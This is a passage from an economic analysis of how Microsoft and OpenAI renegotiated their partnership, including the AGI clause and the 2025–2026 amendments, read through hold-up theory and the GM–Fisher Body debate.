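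The phrase "most economically valuable work" does not specify how to measure work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system outperforms people at everything they do on a computer, and that this work takes up 40% of working hours but earns 55% of wages. The system outperforms people at most economically valuable work if a judge weighs tasks by pay, but not if the judge counts hours. The definition also leaves open whether the system must beat average workers or the best ones, and whether physical work counts if nobody has built a suitable robot.

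The contract was therefore incomplete, and the board's right to declare AGI worked like a residual control right. Both companies could observe how a model performed, but whether it was AGI was not verifiable. As The Information noted during the Musk trial, even experts struggle to define the term. Nadella preferred a much stricter standard. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" and suggested looking for 10% annual growth in the world economy instead.

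The profit test replaced this question with one about money, but the answer was not much easier to prove. A court can check from audited accounts whether a company has earned $100 billion, but to decide whether a system is *able* to earn it, the court would have to forecast prices, computing costs and competition, perhaps for many years. OpenAI could easily produce a forecast that passed the test, and Microsoft one that failed it. Microsoft's reported right of approval would have helped it more than the $100 billion threshold did.

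Engineers face a similar problem when they specify goals for an AI system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an incomplete contract to a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise. Neither the parties to a contract nor the designers of an AI system can list everything they care about in every situation. People can rely on courts, customs and shared norms to fill the gaps in a contract, and the paper argues that AI systems will need some way of drawing on the same norms.

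### What the threat was worth

The clause could have value to OpenAI even if its legal case was weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to post-AGI technology is worth 100 to Microsoft and that a declaration would have a 0.2 probability of surviving in court. A declaration would cost Microsoft 20 on average (0.2 × 100), so a risk-neutral Microsoft, one that cares only about the average outcome, would pay up to 20 to remove the clause.

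Legal costs and delay increase that figure. If the lawsuit costs Microsoft 5, and going without new models during the case costs it 10 even if it wins, the expected loss is 20 + (0.8 × 10) + 5, or 33. These figures assume that OpenAI is certain to declare AGI. If Microsoft thinks there is a one in four chance of that, removing the clause is worth about 8.

The October 2025 terms reduced the amount at risk. If the models and products that Microsoft was now sure to keep made up 80 of the 100, only 20 would depend on the panel. If the panel still had a 0.2 probability of upholding a declaration, Microsoft's expected loss would be 4 before costs.

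### The clause in the 2025 talks

Most of what is known about OpenAI's use of the clause comes from unnamed sources. Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Microsoft wanted to remove the clause or secure exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. The Journal also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed whether a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer could count as AGI. Programming is a small part of all economically valuable work, so if OpenAI seriously considered declaring AGI on that basis, it was probably thinking about its bargaining position.

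That month, Wired described an internal dispute over an unreleased OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Its sources said that publishing the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, because it would have committed OpenAI to specific claims about what more advanced systems could do. OpenAI replied that the document was an early attempt at classification and not a scientific paper. Companies leave drafts unpublished for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of a strategy to keep the standard for AGI vague. But the sources' concern makes sense, since OpenAI would have lost the benefit of a vague standard by making it more precise.

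Microsoft got part of what it reportedly wanted. It secured non-exclusive access to models developed after AGI, and the clause remained, but with a panel rather than OpenAI's board alone determining whether AGI had been reached. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing and approved the recapitalisation. If it made those concessions to end the board's unilateral power, OpenAI had successfully held it up. However, the public record does not show which concessions were made in exchange for which, and Microsoft was using its own veto over the recapitalisation at the same time.

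OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to weaken the clause. The Decoder reported in December 2024, before the worst of the dispute, that both companies were considering dropping it as OpenAI planned to become a more conventional company. If both wanted it gone, Microsoft would have had to give up less to remove it.

### The mission, and transfers of control

OpenAI can reply that the clause was meant to protect its nonprofit's mission. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was intended to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities, but notes that it also gave OpenAI leverage in renegotiation. Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI had told investors that its mission took precedence over profit, in an August 2018 term sheet for its planned for-profit company described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). OpenAI also advised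 them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

This explains why OpenAI wanted the clause in 2019, but a company can still use a safeguard as leverage. The 2023 profit test had little to do with whether a system was safe to sell. In October 2025 OpenAI gave Microsoft access to post-AGI models as part of a commercial agreement, although the original clause was meant to withhold them from Microsoft. The announcement's reference to safety guardrails preserved some of the clause's original purpose, but the announcement did not say what the guardrails were.

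OpenAI has another defence in economic theory. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but also cares about things that can't be measured in money, such as reputation or the purpose of the business. Because their contract is bound to be incomplete, they can agree that control will pass from one to the other when a particular event occurs, which in some cases works better than giving either of them permanent control. Debt is the familiar example, since a company's owners run it while they make their payments, but creditors can take over if they default.

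The AGI clause resembles such an arrangement, with the nonprofit's mission in place of the entrepreneur's private aims. OpenAI would have regained control over the technology through success rather than default. On this view, a declaration of AGI would have carried out the original bargain, and Microsoft would have had no more reason to complain than a borrower whose lender enforces a loan.

But Aghion and Bolton's solution requires an event that outsiders can verify. A missed payment is such an event, and a lender cannot create one by announcing it. OpenAI's board could declare AGI under a definition nobody knew how to apply, and OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration. The 2025 change brought the clause closer to meeting the requirement by moving the decision from the board to a panel, though the panel would still have had to work out what AGI meant.

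OpenAI never invoked the clause. That doesn't rule out hold-up, since a threat can change a negotiation without being carried out, but Microsoft may not have believed the threat. Declaring AGI in mid-2025 would probably have started a lawsuit with Microsoft, whose approval OpenAI needed to recapitalise before SoftBank's deadline. Microsoft had more to fear from a declaration in later years, once OpenAI had recapitalised and no longer needed Microsoft's approval.

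## The case that this was ordinary renegotiation: the 2026 amendment and three tests

Microsoft and OpenAI describe their revisions as routine changes to a partnership in a fast-moving business. In April 2026 Microsoft wrote that "the rapid pace of innovation" required the two companies to keep adapting their terms, for their own benefit and their customers'. This is plausible. When they signed the first contract, ChatGPT was more than three years away and $1 billion was a large sum for OpenAI. By 2026 OpenAI was ordering hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

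But even if both companies gained, one may still have been held up. The printer who accepts a lower price also gains, compared with losing the customer. When two parties freely sign a deal, each expects to be better off than without one. Three other questions are more useful: whether the companies used powers they had bargained for at the start, whether fear of exploitation changed what they invested in, and whether the terms changed because one side's alternatives had improved or because new terms were better for both.

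### From the Amazon contract to the April amendment

On 3 November 2025, six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. OpenAI (2025) said it would start using the capacity immediately, with all of it due by the end of 2026. The October terms allowed this because OpenAI was buying computing for its own use, not selling its models through Amazon.

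The next deal, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 February 2026, did involve selling. Amazon would invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI would buy another $100 billion of computing over eight years, including capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run teams of AI agents, and the two companies would build a "stateful runtime environment" for Amazon's customers. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended, so a successful challenge by Microsoft could have cost OpenAI much more than lost sales.

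A stateless service handles each request separately, so the customer's software must resend any context the model needs. A stateful service keeps that context, such as earlier work and the user's identity. The distinction mattered because the October agreement reserved API products for Azure but let OpenAI offer other products on any cloud. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Azure remained the exclusive provider of stateless APIs, that any stateless requests from the work with Amazon would run on Azure, and that Azure would continue to host Frontier. They added that partnerships like Amazon's "were always contemplated" under their agreements and that the AGI terms had not changed.

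The argument continued, and on 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. According to Tanna (2026), in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, Microsoft executives believed that the plan to offer Frontier through Amazon was unworkable and would violate the spirit of their agreement with OpenAI, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," said an unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's position. Less than three weeks earlier, Microsoft had said publicly that it was "excited to see" what OpenAI and Amazon would build. The companies were already negotiating when the threat appeared in the press, so it is better evidence of hard bargaining than of a plan to go to court.

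Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the new terms themselves over the following weeks (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*), and the companies announced them on 27 April. Foley (2026) noted that day in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft had taken no legal action.

### The April 2026 ledger

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
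| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Sales through other clouds | Allowed for non-API products only, until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| Azure's position | Exclusive host of the API until AGI | Primary cloud; OpenAI's products ship there first, with one exception |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
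| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, at the same percentage, under a cap reported at $38 billion |

The exception to "Azure first" applies if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities a product needs. Foley and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* both paraphrased this with "or". If either condition is enough, OpenAI can launch elsewhere when Azure has a shortage. If both must hold, Microsoft could insist that OpenAI wait until Azure is ready. The full contract may be clearer than the announcement, but the published wording leaves room for another dispute over delays.

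The $38 billion figure for the cap comes from one unnamed source, and Palyekar (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, wrote that Reuters could not verify it. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, as press reports say, it would reach the cap after earning $190 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies OpenAI would otherwise have paid $135 billion, which at 20% would require revenue of $675 billion. The saving is therefore large only if OpenAI grows enormously, and the estimate doesn't account for the chance that a finding of AGI would have stopped the payments before 2030.

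By dropping the AGI clause, both companies replaced terms that depended on an uncertain event with fixed ones. OpenAI got an immediate end to exclusivity, without having to prove to a panel that it had reached AGI, along with an end date and a cap on its payments. Microsoft got a share of revenue that a declaration of AGI could not interrupt. OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing, and Palyekar reported that the cap could strengthen its pitch to investors. The announcement did not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which AGI would also have ended.

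### Powers the companies had bargained for

Microsoft's leverage in spring 2026 came from Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. OpenAI first accepted exclusivity in 2019 and kept the API portion in October 2025, when investors valued it at $500 billion and it could hardly have misunderstood the terms. Microsoft was also using the right for its original purpose, to stop OpenAI from selling the same service through a competitor. The veto over OpenAI's restructuring is a harder case, because Microsoft obtained it to protect its investment but may have used it to win computing contracts.

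OpenAI's conduct is easier to criticise on this point. If it designed the stateful product partly to escape the restriction on APIs, it exploited a gap in the contract after Microsoft had built data centres and products around exclusivity. That is close to the textbook description of hold-up. Microsoft's complaint about the agreement's "spirit" is in effect an accusation of hold-up, though nobody quoted in the reports used the term.

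There are two good replies, though neither is conclusive. First, agents that work on long projects need to remember what they have done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to build a stateful service whatever the contract said. But OpenAI could have built the service on Azure. Second, Microsoft had agreed in writing that partnerships like this one were always contemplated, which would have been hard to explain in court. But Microsoft may have approved of the partnership in general while objecting to how Amazon planned to deliver the product.

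As with the veto, a company can hold up its partner by exercising a legitimate right, so these arguments are mainly about whether each company acted fairly.

### Investment and second suppliers

If either company had seriously feared exploitation, we would expect it to have invested less in the relationship or spent money on alternatives, but investment did not fall. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure for the September quarter was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. That is two-thirds higher than the average quarter of the previous fiscal year, and it came after exclusivity had ended. Microsoft's net property and equipment also grew from $205 billion to $313 billion over the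 year to June 2026, though much of this serves other customers.

These figures are revenue, not profit, and Microsoft does not separate OpenAI's purchases of computing from its revenue-share payments, but they show how much Microsoft relied on one customer. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the fiscal year. As the newsletter Where's Your Ed At explains, Bloomberg assumed that those sales kept growing at 123% a year, which gave a total of roughly $34 billion. The exact share depends on that assumption, but it seems safe to say that it was more than half. For OpenAI's share to be below half, Microsoft would have needed AI sales of more than $48 billion, and on its earnings call for the March quarter it put its annualised AI revenue at $37 billion.

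Microsoft had an unusually good reason to keep building, because OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. A firm purchase commitment protects a supplier from hold-up in the same way as an enforceable price. Foley reported that at the end of 2025 OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. But the commitment protects Microsoft only if OpenAI keeps it, and OpenAI might be unable to pay, or might ask for easier terms once Microsoft had built the capacity. Microsoft's annual report lists "potential renegotiation of commitments" among the factors it considers in estimating future revenue from its contracts. The phrase covers all of Microsoft's customers, but few of them could do as much damage by renegotiating as OpenAI could.

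Both companies also invested in alternatives to each other. OpenAI's two Amazon contracts came to $138 billion, more than half its latest Azure commitment. It had been using Google's cloud since a deal in summer 2025, and AFP's *OpenAI signs $38 bn infrastructure deal with cloud giant AWS* (2025) listed Oracle, Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia among its other partners. Microsoft announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. By the June 2026 quarter, Microsoft (2026) was reporting a $3.2 billion gain on the investment. It had also begun putting its own MAI models into Bing and PowerPoint.

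OpenAI's contracts with Amazon don't look much like the standby facilities that Klein, Crawford and Alchian described. OpenAI planned to use the capacity immediately, and it was short of computing power for most of the period. Adapting its software to Amazon's Trainium chips may even make OpenAI more dependent on Amazon, an odd choice if its main concern was to avoid dependence.

Microsoft's diversification looks more like insurance. It had a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so its own models partly duplicate models it could already use. Foley quotes the analyst David Berry, who said that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. He saw this as part of a general shift towards using several suppliers to reduce the risk of lock-in. But Berry also called Anthropic "arguably" the industry leader, and a cloud company would want to offer the leading models even if it trusted OpenAI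 completely. Microsoft also hadn't moved very far from OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reported in summer 2026 that an executive had told staff to use OpenAI's model by default.

So there is little sign that fear of hold-up reduced investment, and some sign that it encouraged Microsoft to develop alternatives. Nobody can observe how much the companies would have built together if they had fully trusted each other. Microsoft might have kept the two data centre deals it abandoned in 2025 if its contract had tied OpenAI to Azure for longer, or it might have judged them too expensive under any contract.

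### Better terms for both, or a stronger position for one

Several changes between 2019 and 2026 made exclusivity less valuable to the partnership as a whole. OpenAI's need for computing outgrew what Microsoft could supply, which is enough to explain the January 2025 revision. By 2026 many businesses kept their data and software on Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI was losing sales because its products weren't available there.

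The October 2025 recapitalisation also gave Microsoft a reason to care less about exclusivity. Its new, uncapped shares gave it about a quarter of whatever OpenAI gained by selling through Amazon. According to the February statement, OpenAI's revenue-share payments had also always covered sales through other cloud companies. Microsoft would therefore collect part of OpenAI's revenue from Amazon's customers until the payments ended or reached their cap.

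OpenAI's alternatives were improving at the same time. Amazon was offering $50 billion and a large sales force, and OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft's approval to recapitalise. These changes should have helped it negotiate better terms even if everything else had stayed the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two explanations can both be true. Suppose that selling through Amazon is worth 100 to OpenAI and costs Microsoft 40 in lost business. Ending exclusivity creates a net gain of 60, so the companies should do it whoever has the stronger bargaining position, which affects only the price. If a court would certainly uphold Microsoft's rights, OpenAI must pay Microsoft to give them up. If they split the gain equally, OpenAI pays 70, which covers Microsoft's loss of 40 and leaves each company 30 better off.

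Now suppose that Microsoft has only an even chance of winning in court, and ignore legal costs. Without an agreement, OpenAI can expect to gain 50 and Microsoft to lose 20, for a combined 30. An agreement is still worth 60, so it adds 30 for them to divide. Splitting that equally leaves OpenAI with 65 and Microsoft with −5, so OpenAI pays 35 instead of 70. The companies sign the same amendment in both cases, and both do better than they would have in court. But in the second case Microsoft is worse off than if OpenAI had never challenged its exclusivity.

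Microsoft's share price is consistent with the second case. The Next Web reported that it fell about 3% on the day of the announcement, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. That suggests investors thought Microsoft had given up more than it received, though a single day's movement can have many causes, and some investors may have expected Microsoft to keep its exclusivity without a fight. The price OpenAI paid for its freedom is hard to calculate because it includes the payments Microsoft no longer makes and the guarantee of revenue through 2030, and the companies have not published the amounts.

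The three revisions have different explanations. The January 2025 revision looks most like a joint adjustment, because Microsoft gave up a right it could not fully use. The October 2025 revision owed much more to bargaining power, since each company needed the other's consent and one of them had a deadline. In April 2026, ending exclusivity probably benefited the partnership as a whole, but the timing and terms reflected OpenAI's new alternatives.

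### The warning from Fisher Body

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether hold-up occurred in their standard example, General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 GM signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all of its closed car bodies from Fisher, at Fisher's costs plus 17.6%. The exclusivity was meant to protect Fisher from hold-up by GM, because Fisher had to invest in equipment that only GM could use. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either company had expected. In their 1978 paper, Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that this growth and the exclusivity clause allowed Fisher to hold up GM, by charging too much and refusing to build its plants next to GM's, until GM bought the rest of the company in 1926.

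Ronald Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, examined the historical records and concluded that the hold-up had not happened. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and Fisher had built plants near GM's. Coase thought GM completed the purchase mainly to bring the Fisher brothers, who ran the business, more fully into its management. Robert Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, also rejected the original story and argued that the merger itself gave the brothers more leverage over GM.

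Benjamin Klein (2000) defended a narrower version of the argument in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. He argued that the contract worked well for several years and broke down around 1925, when demand outgrew it. GM wanted a new body plant in Flint, Michigan, and Fisher would not make the investment on the existing terms. Klein's reply describes a hold-up that followed years of good relations, so evidence that two companies usually cooperated cannot rule one out.

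Microsoft and OpenAI have a similar mix of partial ownership, exclusivity and unforeseen demand, so it would be easy to fit their story to hold-up theory in the same way. The public evidence is also thinner than the archives that Coase and Klein disputed. GM ended its dispute by buying its supplier, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties. That might mean that neither felt badly exploited, though regulators were already asking whether Microsoft had too much power over OpenAI, and a full merger was probably never an option.
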